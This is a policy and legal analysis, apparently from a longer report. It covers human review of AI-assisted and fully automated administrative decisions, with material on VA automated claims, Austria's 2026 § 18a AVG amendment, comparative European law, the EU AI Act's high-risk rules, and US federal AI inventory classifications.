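In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors' first answers were wrong in 215 of 736 decisions. CORA was right in 171 of those and wrong in the other 44. It was also wrong in 48 cases that the doctors had first answered correctly. From these counts, CORA was wrong in 92 cases overall, an accuracy of 87.5%. The doctors would have done better than their 82.6% if they had accepted every answer CORA gave.

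But the doctors could have done better still by choosing well between their own answers and CORA's. At least one of the two was right in 692 of the 736 cases, so a perfect reviewer would have reached 94%. Nobody chooses perfectly, but the doctors were right in some cases that CORA got wrong.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much newer model. In a randomised study, 101 US doctors wrote treatment plans for real cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but many AI systems working alone still scored higher. The doctors often left out valuable recommendations from the model. If they had included these, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and the model as they used it.

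Omissions also accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' own advice, so a reviewer could help most by adding what is missing.

Other medical trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' performance but doctors using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. It also describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

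A person and a model together can outperform either alone only if they make different mistakes and the person can tell whose answer is better. Allegheny's staff had information from a phone call that could expose a wrong score. An official at the housing office could phone Novak about the deposit and learn a fact that no summary of the file contains. If the official has only the model's draft and ten minutes, she has little to add. These results support giving reviewers more information and time, although an agency might also cite them as a reason to remove the reviewer.

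Test accuracy is not a sufficient reason to remove the human check in public administration. A hardship clause, for example, requires an official to make a judgement for which she can be held to account. The case for a routine human check is weaker for a narrow question, such as whether a balance exceeds €5,000.

### Automated decisions at Veterans Affairs

Robert Orifici, a senior technology official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told a House hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI and automation only support the decision, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

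The department does grant claims with no human involved when it pays benefits to the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes software that takes data from scanned documents, applies rules that staff wrote in advance, authorises payment and produces the letter. If the rules do not allow a grant, the claim goes to an employee. Orifici's statement may still be true, because he was talking about disability claims.

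This software is rule-based, not generative. The department also has generative chat tools, including VA GPT, but FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* describes their use in health care, not in deciding these claims.

Inspectors examined a sample of 160 from about 8,100 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but none of the 160 decisions listed the evidence properly, and 145 letters left out findings in the survivor's favour. Those findings matter even after a grant because they generally bind officials who look at the claim later.

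Nine of the 160 sampled grants had errors that affected payments. Inspectors estimated that about 5% of the grants had such errors, but because the sample was small, their headline figure is the more cautious "at least 2 percent". They estimated that improper payments totaled at least $2.7 million. WFDD (2026) reports that in one case the software granted benefits because the veteran had service-related hypertension, although the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

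In April 2020 an analyst reported the main defect, which was that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The office in charge closed the report the same month without acting, because it thought the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement. The defect was still there more than three years later. Human review failed in this case because nobody with authority over the software corrected an error that a person had already caught.

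Later quality checks were unlikely to find the defect. Reviewers used a shorter checklist for automated decisions than for ordinary ones. It covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and whether the grant was right, but not whether the letter contained everything the law required.

The department defended separate checklists by saying that the ordinary one checks for variation between employees, which software with fixed rules does not have. This is a fair point, and it means that one careful reading of a standard letter should have been enough to find the defect. The VA Office of Inspector General agreed that the checklists need not be identical, but said that the one for automated decisions must be able to detect unlawful decisions. The department accepted that recommendation and promised changes to the software, but maintained that its automated decisions comply with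 the law.

Errors in generative text would be harder to find by sampling because they vary from case to case. If 5% of a model's drafts contained a serious error, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of including none of them. Reviewers would also have to compare each draft with its case file, because the faulty ones might look just like the others.

Employees make many errors too. In August 2026 the same inspector general reported on cases in which staff had proposed or made cuts to disability pay. MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General* says staff mishandled an estimated 9,300 of 27,100 cases, or about 34%. Sending a case to an employee therefore does not guarantee a lawful decision. The figure does not show whether staff or software is better, because reducing a benefit is a different task from granting one.

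The assurance that an employee decides disability claims depends on whether enough employees have enough time. Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, said the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. About 600,000 claims were pending. She also said that automation and AI pilots often produced incorrect information, that examiners felt like unpaid software testers, and that the department punished them for missing production targets.

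Budzinski is a political opponent of the administration, and FedScoop reports no figures that would test her account of the tools. But earlier research found that people rely too much on software under the conditions she describes.

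## May a public body issue decisions with no human involved?

Software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs can grant a survivor's claim without an employee considering it first. A public body in the EU can work this way only if a law authorises it, under an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR. Ana Novak's city could not rely on her consent instead, because her consent would hardly be free if she could lose the benefit by refusing.

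That exception, Article 22(2)(b), applies if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. It does not list those measures. Article 22(3) lists the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but it refers only to the exceptions for contracts and consent. The officials who drafted Austria's new law were unsure how far this list binds a legislature. The CJEU had already partly answered this in the SCHUFA ruling, where it counted the same three rights among the measures a national law must contain, so a law that gave Novak no way to reach a human would be hard to defend.

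According to the GDPR's preamble, the legal basis for the exception can be something other than an act of parliament if the country's constitution permits it, as long as it is clear and people can foresee its effects. Apart from stricter conditions for sensitive data, Article 22 also lets each state choose which decisions to automate, and legislatures have made very different choices.

### Austria's 2026 amendment

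Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) sets the default rules for proceedings before the country's authorities. According to epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights organisation, it covers matters from social assistance to building permits unless a field has its own procedural rules. Under § 18(3), an official has to approve every written decision, including those a computer prints in bulk. The 2026 amendment adds § 18a, which lets authorities issue written decisions without that approval.

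The National Council, the lower house of parliament, passed the amendment on 23 September 2026. The three governing parties (ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS) voted for it, and the FPÖ and the Greens voted against it (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The Federal Council, which represents the states, approved it on 8 October, again without the opposition parties' support (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, parliamentary press release, 2026).

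Parlament Österreich's *Textgegenüberstellung* shows the government's bill alongside the old law. The new rules take effect at the end of the day the Act is published, but before an authority can automate decisions, it needs a legal provision, normally a regulation, that names the matters open to automation. It also needs a tested system and a notice on its website. It can then use the system only in proceedings that begin after the notice appears.

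The highest authority in each field issues the regulation naming the matters that may be decided with no human involved. This may be a federal minister or, for a municipality's own affairs, the municipal council. Where the highest authority has not named a matter, the authority that decides the cases can name it, so a housing office could in principle authorise its own software. § 18a itself excludes only the part of the AVG on legal remedies.

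A matter must also be suitable for automation, given its facts, the legal questions it raises and the state of the art. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the bill, describe the typical case as a mass procedure in which the law largely fixes the result and an official would only need to look at documents or entries on a form. The notes do not rule out automating discretionary decisions. An authority could decide in advance how it will use its discretion, for example in an internal instruction, and program the software accordingly.

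Novak's city could do this with its hardship clause by ruling that anyone whose rent takes more than half their income is in hardship. Software could then apply the clause consistently. But a hardship clause exists partly for circumstances that nobody foresaw, and a loan for a father's funeral may be one of them.

Because the law refers to the state of the art, its scope can also grow without another vote. A matter too complex for today's software may become suitable as models improve.

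### "Determining influence"

Austria's Constitutional Court accepted computer-generated decisions in 1987. It held that the constitution does not require a signature, or even that the decision reflect a particular person's mental process. The Australian judges in *Pintarich* later reached nearly the opposite result under their own law. The Austrian court did require that the authority named in the decision had caused it and could exert a "determining influence" on the automated process.

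According to an earlier judgment, from 1980, a computer's output can express an authority's will in two ways. Either the responsible official approves the printout, or the authority approves a program that leaves the staff who operate it no choice. In the second case, anyone who knows the program and the data can work out the decision in advance.

§ 18a(4) requires technical and organisational measures that secure this influence. At a minimum, it sets four conditions:

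- The authority can trace sufficiently well how the system works.
- A competent or higher authority has tested the system before use and documented the test.
- The authority can intervene in the process.
- Ongoing checks ensure that decisions are lawful and allow the authority to revoke faulty ones in time.

These conditions apply to every kind of software, but the drafters expect more from AI. According to the explanatory notes, an official's approval can be enough for a rule-based system, because its program fixes every result in advance. A system that uses machine learning may produce results that nobody can predict exactly, and factors outside the law may influence them unnoticed. The authority therefore has to be able to trace the training data as well. The system should generally not keep changing how it reaches results while in use, and any adaptation to a new law or court ruling needs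 new approval and another test. An authority that rented a commercial language model would presumably have to stay on one version or repeat the test after each update.

The drafters admit that a strict reading of the first condition would make machine learning practically unusable. They therefore accept "sufficient" traceability, meaning that the authority has enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results. This is a weaker form of influence than the one the court considered in 1980. A city that knows its model decides 98% of claims correctly can forecast results well across the caseload without having determined the outcome of Novak's claim.

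epicenter.works objects that the four conditions are ordinary IT governance and avoid the question of whether determining influence exists at all. The objection has little force for rule-based software, where approval of the program really does settle the results. It is much stronger for generative AI. One could reply that an authority cannot predict exactly what its human officials will decide either, but it can instruct an official, ask her to explain herself and discipline her.

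A decision made with no human involved is not valid if no regulation or other legal provision covers the matter, or if the official electronic signature is missing. If the authority skipped the test phase, the decision is unlawful but still stands unless the recipient objects in time.

### The objection and the power to revoke

Each automated decision must carry the authority's name and electronic signature, the date, and a notice that the decision is fully automated, but it need not name an official. ÖRAK, the Austrian bar, criticised this in its comments on the draft, arguing that final responsibility must lie with a human and not only with "the authority". The drafters also say that a plain-language summary must accompany each decision, but § 18a in the bill does not require one.

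The drafters define a decision as "fully automated" if no official checks and confirms its content before it is issued, even if an official typed in the data or the authority later inspects a sample. The old rule still applies if an official examines a draft comprehensively and then approves it. An official who signed an AI draft without reading it would therefore have a weak argument that she had made an ordinary decision.

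Under § 57b, the recipient has two weeks to object in writing. She has to identify the decision but doesn't have to give a reason. The objection voids the decision retroactively, even if it was correct. A human then has to approve the new decision, which the recipient can challenge in court.

Austria's remedy is generous in that Novak would only need to ask for a person. An ordinary appeal would require her to find the flaw in the decision, which can be hard because language models can write convincing letters that cite rules out of context. Because objecting is this easy, a well-advised claimant might object to every automated refusal, and automation would then save the authority work mainly on grants and undisputed bills.

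Objecting can also be risky for someone who receives part of what she asked for. If the software granted Novak €250 a month and she objected that she should get €320, the whole decision would become void. She would have no award until an official reconsidered the claim, and the official might grant less than €250.

Under separate rules for small fines, authorities may fully automate penal orders of up to €600 and certain traffic fines that they issue without knowing who the driver was. The older remedies still apply, and an official has to handle the ordinary proceedings that follow if someone contests a penal order or leaves an anonymous fine unpaid.

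Once the period for objecting has passed, § 68(2a) allows the authority or a higher authority to revoke or change an automated decision within two months of its issue, even to the recipient's disadvantage. They need no particular ground, but they must spare acquired rights as far as possible, and a human must approve any replacement decision. The drafters compare the power to an emergency brake for errors that may have affected many cases, and say correctness should take priority over legal certainty.

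In Novak's case, the city could grant her benefit in March and withdraw it in April because it suspected a fault in the software. By then she might have turned down a cheaper flat. She could cite the requirement to spare acquired rights, but that wouldn't guarantee that she kept the benefit.

As the drafters point out, an authority can still correct errors in the citizen's favour after the time limit, because an older provision of the AVG lets it do so at any time. However, nobody has a right to make it use that provision. Suppose a city issues 10,000 automated bills and 2% are too high. If half of the 200 people affected object, the other 100 bills become final, and the people who received them depend on the city to find the error and choose to correct it.

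The quality of the ongoing checks therefore matters a great deal, but the bill does not fix how often they must happen. The drafters expect officials to inspect samples as often as suits the field. Klagsverband (2026), an association that litigates against discrimination, had asked for fixed intervals and explicit checks for discrimination, such as statistical comparisons between groups. Neither proposal appears in § 18a, though the drafters state that the safeguards must exclude discrimination.

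### The dispute over § 18a

The government presents the amendment as a tool for routine work. In APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, argues that automating simple, similar cases gives staff more time for complex ones. Examples include fee notices, such as a household's sewer charge. Supporters also argue that automated decisions are not new, because Austrian tax law already allows them. In APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), Ines Holzegger of NEOS adds that many public service posts will stay vacant when their holders leave, so the remaining staff need digital tools.

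The case for issuing decisions with no human involved is strong for a sewer charge. The city knows the property and the tariff, the calculation requires little judgment, and a resident who disagrees can have a person in the same office redo it. But calculating a sewer charge needs only rule-based software, so the example does little to justify a law that also covers language models.

Ministers answered many concerns with assurances that go further than the bill. Pröll said that the law expressly excludes individual building permits, but § 18a contains no such exclusion. A ministry official told the committee that AI would not weigh evidence. The suitability test supports that assurance in many cases, but it does not ban AI from weighing evidence. A later minister, or one of Austria's roughly 2,100 municipalities, could interpret suitability more broadly.

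epicenter.works objects above all that the law does not exclude asylum or social assistance. In its view, parliament should decide whether to automate such sensitive fields, because the authorities that choose now would also benefit from the savings. Michael Schilchegger of the FPÖ similarly wanted the law to list suitable fields and to keep out complex ones such as business licensing.

The risk differs between asylum and social assistance, the two fields that epicenter.works names. Asylum decisions depend on credibility and often involve sensitive data about religion, politics or health, so a regulation that automated them would probably fail the suitability test. The Constitutional Court can annul an unlawful regulation. Social assistance is a more realistic candidate for automation, because much of the work is arithmetic and the caseload is large, but the people affected may find it hard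 to react within two weeks.

Several critics wanted separate treatment for generative AI. Veit Dengler, an independent member of the National Council, supported automation but considered the risk too high unless the law distinguished generative AI from other kinds, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). Süleyman Zorba of the Greens proposed passing only half the bill and reconsidering the rest, but his motion to postpone it failed. He complained in Grüne's *Regierungsabgeordnete winken KI-Bescheide durch* (2026) that nobody in the committee could tell him which AI systems authorities would use, where they would run or who would control them. A coalition member had replied that authorities would build their own systems.

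One critic, epicenter.works, pointed out in its *Offener Brief* (2026), an open letter to parliament from 2 September, that the state's AI assistant, ida, had recently described the serving vice-chancellor as a former member of the government and invented a minister. This shows that an official Austrian system can fabricate information, but ida answers questions rather than issuing decisions, and it had not passed the tests that § 18a requires. The organisation also cites the hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues measured, but these are too old to give a fair estimate for a system that an authority buys now.

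Critics also say that the law shifts risk to the citizen, who has two weeks to act while the authority has two months. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the citizen's objection always succeeds and the authority has to respect acquired rights. But the authority chose the software, tested it and can see thousands of results, while the citizen sees one letter. Because the authority has more information, it would be reasonable for it to bear more of the loss from a mistake, for instance by letting people keep what they received in good faith.

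Opponents can still take the dispute to court. Markus Tschank of the FPÖ called the bill constitutionally questionable, while Selma Yildirim of the SPÖ said it stayed within the constitution. A third of the National Council's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review a federal law. The FPÖ won 57 of the 183 seats in 2024, four short of a third, so it would need support from the Greens or others. Someone who receives an automated decision could also raise the issue after going through the administrative courts.

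In its impact assessment, published by Parlament Österreich, the government says the bill satisfies Article 22. It did not assess the risks to personal data in detail, because these depend on which data each field uses. Data protection lawyers will have more to examine once authorities choose specific matters.

### Germany, Finland and Italy

Germany has allowed fully automated administrative acts since 2017, under stricter conditions. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, as enacted in 2016, permits them only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to judge whether a vague legal term applies). If a legal provision allowed it, a city could automate the check of the €5,000 savings limit, but not decisions under a clause that lets an official disregard savings in cases of hardship. The section covers "automatic devices"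 of any kind, so it does not exclude language models as such.

Germany's rules on full automation are less uniform than § 35a suggests. According to a paper from the Hessischer Landtag, the parliament of the state of Hesse, the federal legislature added automated decisions to the general procedure act to keep it in step with the tax and social benefits codes. Those codes don't contain the same ban on automating discretionary decisions. They allow full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. German housing benefit falls under the social code, so § 35a would not protect a claimant like Novak.

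Novak would have another protection, however. Under both the general act and the social code, an authority that uses automation must take account of relevant facts the person has supplied, even if the automated procedure would not have picked them up. Under a similar rule in tax law, an official has to look at a return if the taxpayer has used the field for special explanations. A comparable rule for housing benefit would send Novak's file to a person because of her brother's letter. Language models weaken the case for this approach, because an authority can now argue that the software has read the letter too.

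Finland regulated automated decisions in 2023 with a new chapter in its Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has concluded in advance that the matter requires no case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The decision must follow from processing rules that people have drawn up based on the law. A person affected by the decision must generally be able to request a free review, unless the decision gives her what she asked for.

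Under the requirement for rules written by people, a language model cannot decide the claim itself, because it derives its behaviour from training data. It is less clear whether a model may extract facts for a rule to use. Reading the balance from a bank statement looks like data entry, but deciding whether the brother's letter proves a loan requires weighing evidence. Under the Finnish approach, an official should do that before the software applies the savings limit.

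Finland gives up some useful automation for this clarity. An authority could not let a model decide questions of hardship, even if tests showed that it judged them better than officials. But anyone who challenged an automated decision could ask for the rule behind it, and the authority would know each result in advance, much as the Austrian court assumed in 1980.

Article 14 of Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, not to make them. The person in charge must keep their autonomy and decision-making power, and remains solely responsible for the outcome. Public bodies must also ensure that people affected can find out how the AI works and trace its use. In 2019, in disputes over software that assigned teachers to schools, the Italian Council of State had already accepted the use of algorithms but required a human contribution capable of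 checking, confirming or refuting the result.

An Italian city could therefore not let a language model refuse Novak's claim, even under the fixed savings limit, but it could let the model draft the refusal for an official to sign. Article 14 does not specify how much time or information the official needs, so an overworked one might approve whatever the model wrote. Making the official solely responsible may encourage her to be careful, but she could also end up taking the blame for faulty software, as Green warned. Novak might then be worse off than an Austrian claimant, who at least learns that no human looked at her case and can demand human review without giving a reason.

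The four countries use different lines, and most combine more than one.

| | Technology | Discretion | Subject matter | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, § 18a AVG | Any software; stricter expectations for AI | Allowed if the matter is suitable | Mostly chosen by regulation | Main safeguard: an objection voids the decision |
| Germany, § 35a as enacted | Any software | Excluded | Needs a legal provision | Ordinary challenge |
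| Finland, 2023 law | Rules written by people | Officials make case-by-case judgements | Authority selects suitable matters | Free review, with an exception for granted requests |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | AI may only support a decision | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Ordinary challenge |

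## What do current rules require of AI-assisted decisions?

Article 22 of the GDPR usually does not apply when an official reads an AI summary of Ana Novak's file and then decides the case independently, because a human took a meaningful part in the decision. The EU's AI Act, a White House memo to US federal agencies and a Canadian government directive can still apply, because they also cover software that only assists an official. Each has its own threshold for how much the software must contribute, and tools below it are exempt from most of the duties, so much of the argument is about whether a tool meets the threshold.

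### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which for public bodies include evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and helping to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list. They are not binding, but the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicts that they will shape how national authorities apply the Act, and reports that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

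According to the draft, essential benefits include housing benefits, so an AI system intended to evaluate Novak's claim is high-risk. A tax remission worth the same amount to her would not count, because it is not a benefit or service as such. The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive until the Commission amends it, and it does not include building permits or trading licences. A model used to advise a city on kiosk licences would therefore not normally be high-risk, even if an applicant who was refused lost her livelihood.

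Adding a human reviewer does not change whether a use is on the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which stays the same whether or not an official checks the output. The rules already require human oversight of high-risk systems, so a supplier cannot treat it as a general exemption from the category.

### Whether a summary is only preparation

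There is an exemption, however, and it is important for generative AI. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on the list is not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions. It must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
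- perform a task that prepares for an assessment.

The exemption rests on the idea that such systems do not materially influence the outcome. It never covers a system that profiles people. The company or public body that develops the system (the provider) decides for itself whether a condition applies.

The draft guidelines include many examples from benefits and asylum offices.

| What the system does | Draft classification | Main reason |
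|---|---|---|
| Finds laws and internal guidelines relevant to a benefit decision | Exempt | It does not analyse the case |
| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Exempt | The official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Writes a neutral summary of an asylum interview | Exempt | It gives no advice and suggests no outcome |
| Corrects the grammar of a finished asylum decision | Exempt | The reasoning and outcome stay the same |
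| Answers legal questions about a particular person's claim for care benefits | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
| Flags benefit claims for possible fraud | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a benefit |
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |

Summaries are therefore mostly exempt, but this is hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft. Under the draft, a tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does too much to count as procedural. A tool that organises asylum files qualifies only if it omits nothing and does not rank the material by importance. Yet every summary omits something, and what it omits depends on what the model treats as important. If a summary of Novak's file omitted her brother's letter, the effect would be much the same as labelling the letter less useful, except that the official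 would see no label.

The Commission says the official still has to look at the originals. In the medical example, she must review the relevant information in the reports before she decides. In another example, software transcribes and summarises an interview with a benefit applicant, and the exemption applies only if the official was present and can check the summary. These conditions are sensible, but the provider claims the exemption before anyone uses the tool, and whether officials meet the conditions depends on workloads at an office the provider does not control.

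The Home Office's summary tool shows the difficulty, although British asylum offices are outside the Act. The tool probably saved time partly because officials read less of the transcript. If officials in an EU country did the same, the reason for the exemption would no longer apply, but the system would stay exempt until an authority challenged the provider's assessment.

Fabrication raises a similar problem. According to the draft, an asylum summariser loses its exemption if it adds elements that are not in the applicant's statements. But classification depends on intended purpose, and no supplier intends its model to fabricate, so a supplier could argue that occasional errors do not affect the exemption. The asylum example does not mention omissions, although omitting a threat could harm an applicant as much as inventing one.

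The Commission partly closes this gap by treating several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision, including where an AI agent coordinates them. A single assistant that searched the housing manual, summarised Novak's file and drafted her refusal would be high-risk as a whole, although the search function alone would be exempt. A city that bought a separate summariser could still claim the exemption for it, provided the summariser's output was not used by a high-risk tool.

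An AI system that writes the reasons for a decision is more likely to be high-risk than one that writes summaries. A model may correct the language of an asylum decision after an official has finished her assessment, but the exemption does not cover a system that formulates legal or factual grounds she has not stated. The same reasoning should apply to housing benefit. The model could polish an official's note on why the loan counted as savings, but it would be supplying the grounds if she asked it to write a refusal based on the file.

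A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment, give it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the requirement that the public entry summarise why the provider considers the system exempt. Providers still name the condition they rely on, but a claimant's lawyer will not find the reason a summariser counts as preparation in the database.

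### Duties for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has further duties. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, an official summary, adds that deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when they are subject to an AI-assisted decision. Public authorities must also make sure the system is registered.

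These duties cover the conditions under which people review AI output, but they do not specify how much an official must read. A trained official with full authority could still approve a recommendation without opening the file. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for benefit disputes, which can easily last longer.

Before a public body starts using a high-risk system, it generally has to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* contains the text of this requirement. The assessment covers how the public body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and how people will oversee it. For example, the assessment could show a city before launch that its housing tool handles informal family loans badly. But because the assessment is done before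 launch, it can only describe the oversight that is planned.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

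The GDPR already gave people a right to information about automated decisions, and the CJEU explained its scope in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that CK was not creditworthy enough. The judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from CK's personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because CK could not be expected to understand them. The judges suggested it might help to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

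If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. So a public body could not refuse to give an explanation simply because its supplier keeps the software confidential.

In practice, the ruling is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's explanation of its own recommendation may not be the real one. The judges suggested explaining how different data would have affected the result, so the housing office could instead tell Novak how often the recommendation changed when the office left out the €6,200 deposit.

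The ruling covers automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. Novak could use it if her city issued the model's refusal directly, or if a court found the output decisive under SCHUFA, but not in an ordinary case where an official made the decision. Article 86 has no such limit because it does not contain the word "solely". In an academic commentary, AlgoSoc argues that the Article 86 right may have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The first reason seems too pessimistic, because most public bodies keep an official involved and the GDPR right often does not apply in those cases.

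The second reason is stronger. Under Article 86, Novak could ask what part a tool had played if it recommended refusing her claim. She would have no such right if an exempt tool wrote the summary that left out her brother's letter, although the omission might have decided her claim. Even where the right applies, it only gets her an explanation, and she would still have to use an ordinary appeal to overturn the refusal.

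### Start dates after the Digital Omnibus

Public bodies do not yet have to meet most of these duties. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027.

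If a public body puts a high-risk system into service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the provider and the public body have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. A city that launched its housing tool in November 2027 could get well over two years more than one that launched the same tool a few weeks later. This rule is harder to apply to language models because suppliers replace them often. Replacing the model could change many recommendations and look like a significant design change, but a supplier might call it routine maintenance.

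Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 because it is outside the chapter that the European Union postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define that category do not apply until December 2027. Someone who asked for an explanation today would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

The Act's high-risk duties are the same for generative AI as for other AI, but some of its other rules treat generative AI separately. One requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. It has just taken full effect, as systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark does little for someone in Novak's position, because it may disappear when the city prints the letter and would not show whether an official had checked the contents.

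### The US "principal basis" test

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memo that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies only to federal agencies, so it would not cover a city's own housing office. The memo classes an AI use as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It largely continued the Biden administration's rules, which used a similar test.

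Some uses, such as medical devices and biometric identification, are presumed to be high-impact. Agency officials can decide that a particular use is not high-impact, but they must keep track of those decisions.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* lists the minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its users, provide fail-safes, offer a consistent appeal process and let users give feedback. An affected person should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. OMB told agencies to safely stop any use that did not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026.

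These safeguards are good on paper, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them, and small, short pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions. The memo is also an instruction to agencies rather than a statute, and it gives applicants no new right to sue. Its high-impact test is the same for all kinds of AI, although the memo separately required agencies to write policies on acceptable uses of generative AI.

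### How agencies classified their own systems

Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the share that is high-impact varies widely. In the 2025 inventories, 59% of uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs were high-impact, compared with 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at the Department of Homeland Security. At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), two of nearly 450 uses were high-impact, and neither was yet in operation, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*.

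These percentages do not show which agencies classified their systems correctly. A department that lists many medical tools should have a higher share of high-impact uses than one that lists mostly office software. NASA, which rarely decides anything about individuals' rights, reported one high-impact use out of 425. But HHS deals with health, and the definition of high-impact includes effects on health. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop she was surprised that the department had so few high-impact uses.

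Individual entries are better evidence. One HHS tool extracts details about parents from notices concerning children separated from their families at the border. The department classified it as safety-impacting in 2024 but decided in 2025 that it was not high-impact, on the grounds that it only extracts key data points and its output is not a principal basis for decisions. This reasoning is the American version of the argument that summarising is preparation. It is reasonable if staff check each notice, but if the tool misses a parent and nobody reads the original, the extracted data may largely determine what happens next.

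Another entry describes generative AI that would read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS did not even list it as presumed high-impact, although a low first score could end an applicant's chances if no person then reads her essay. The tool was not yet in use, so HHS could still reconsider.

How an agency describes a system can also affect its classification. In 2024 HHS reported a tool that would process warnings about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 includes extracting data and checking forms for completeness, but not setting priorities. The department may have removed that function or only stopped mentioning it.

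DHS revised its inventory in summer 2026, months after the deadline. It downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" without stating a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. It also downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, saying the database was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. DHS reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact, but marked the appeal process as not applicable.

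Downgrading an AI use removes the evidence an outsider would need to judge the downgrade. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that each downgrade should come with a written justification. Even so, a revised inventory is better than one that nobody corrects, and DHS still listed more than 50 high-impact uses.

### How human review takes a system out of the category

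Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, explains how the words "principal basis" create a loophole. An agency can argue that the AI output was never a principal basis because an official made the final call. Her main example is a network of surveillance towers that detect people near the border and alert agents. DHS classified the towers as not high-impact because the AI only reports that something it was trained to detect is present. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

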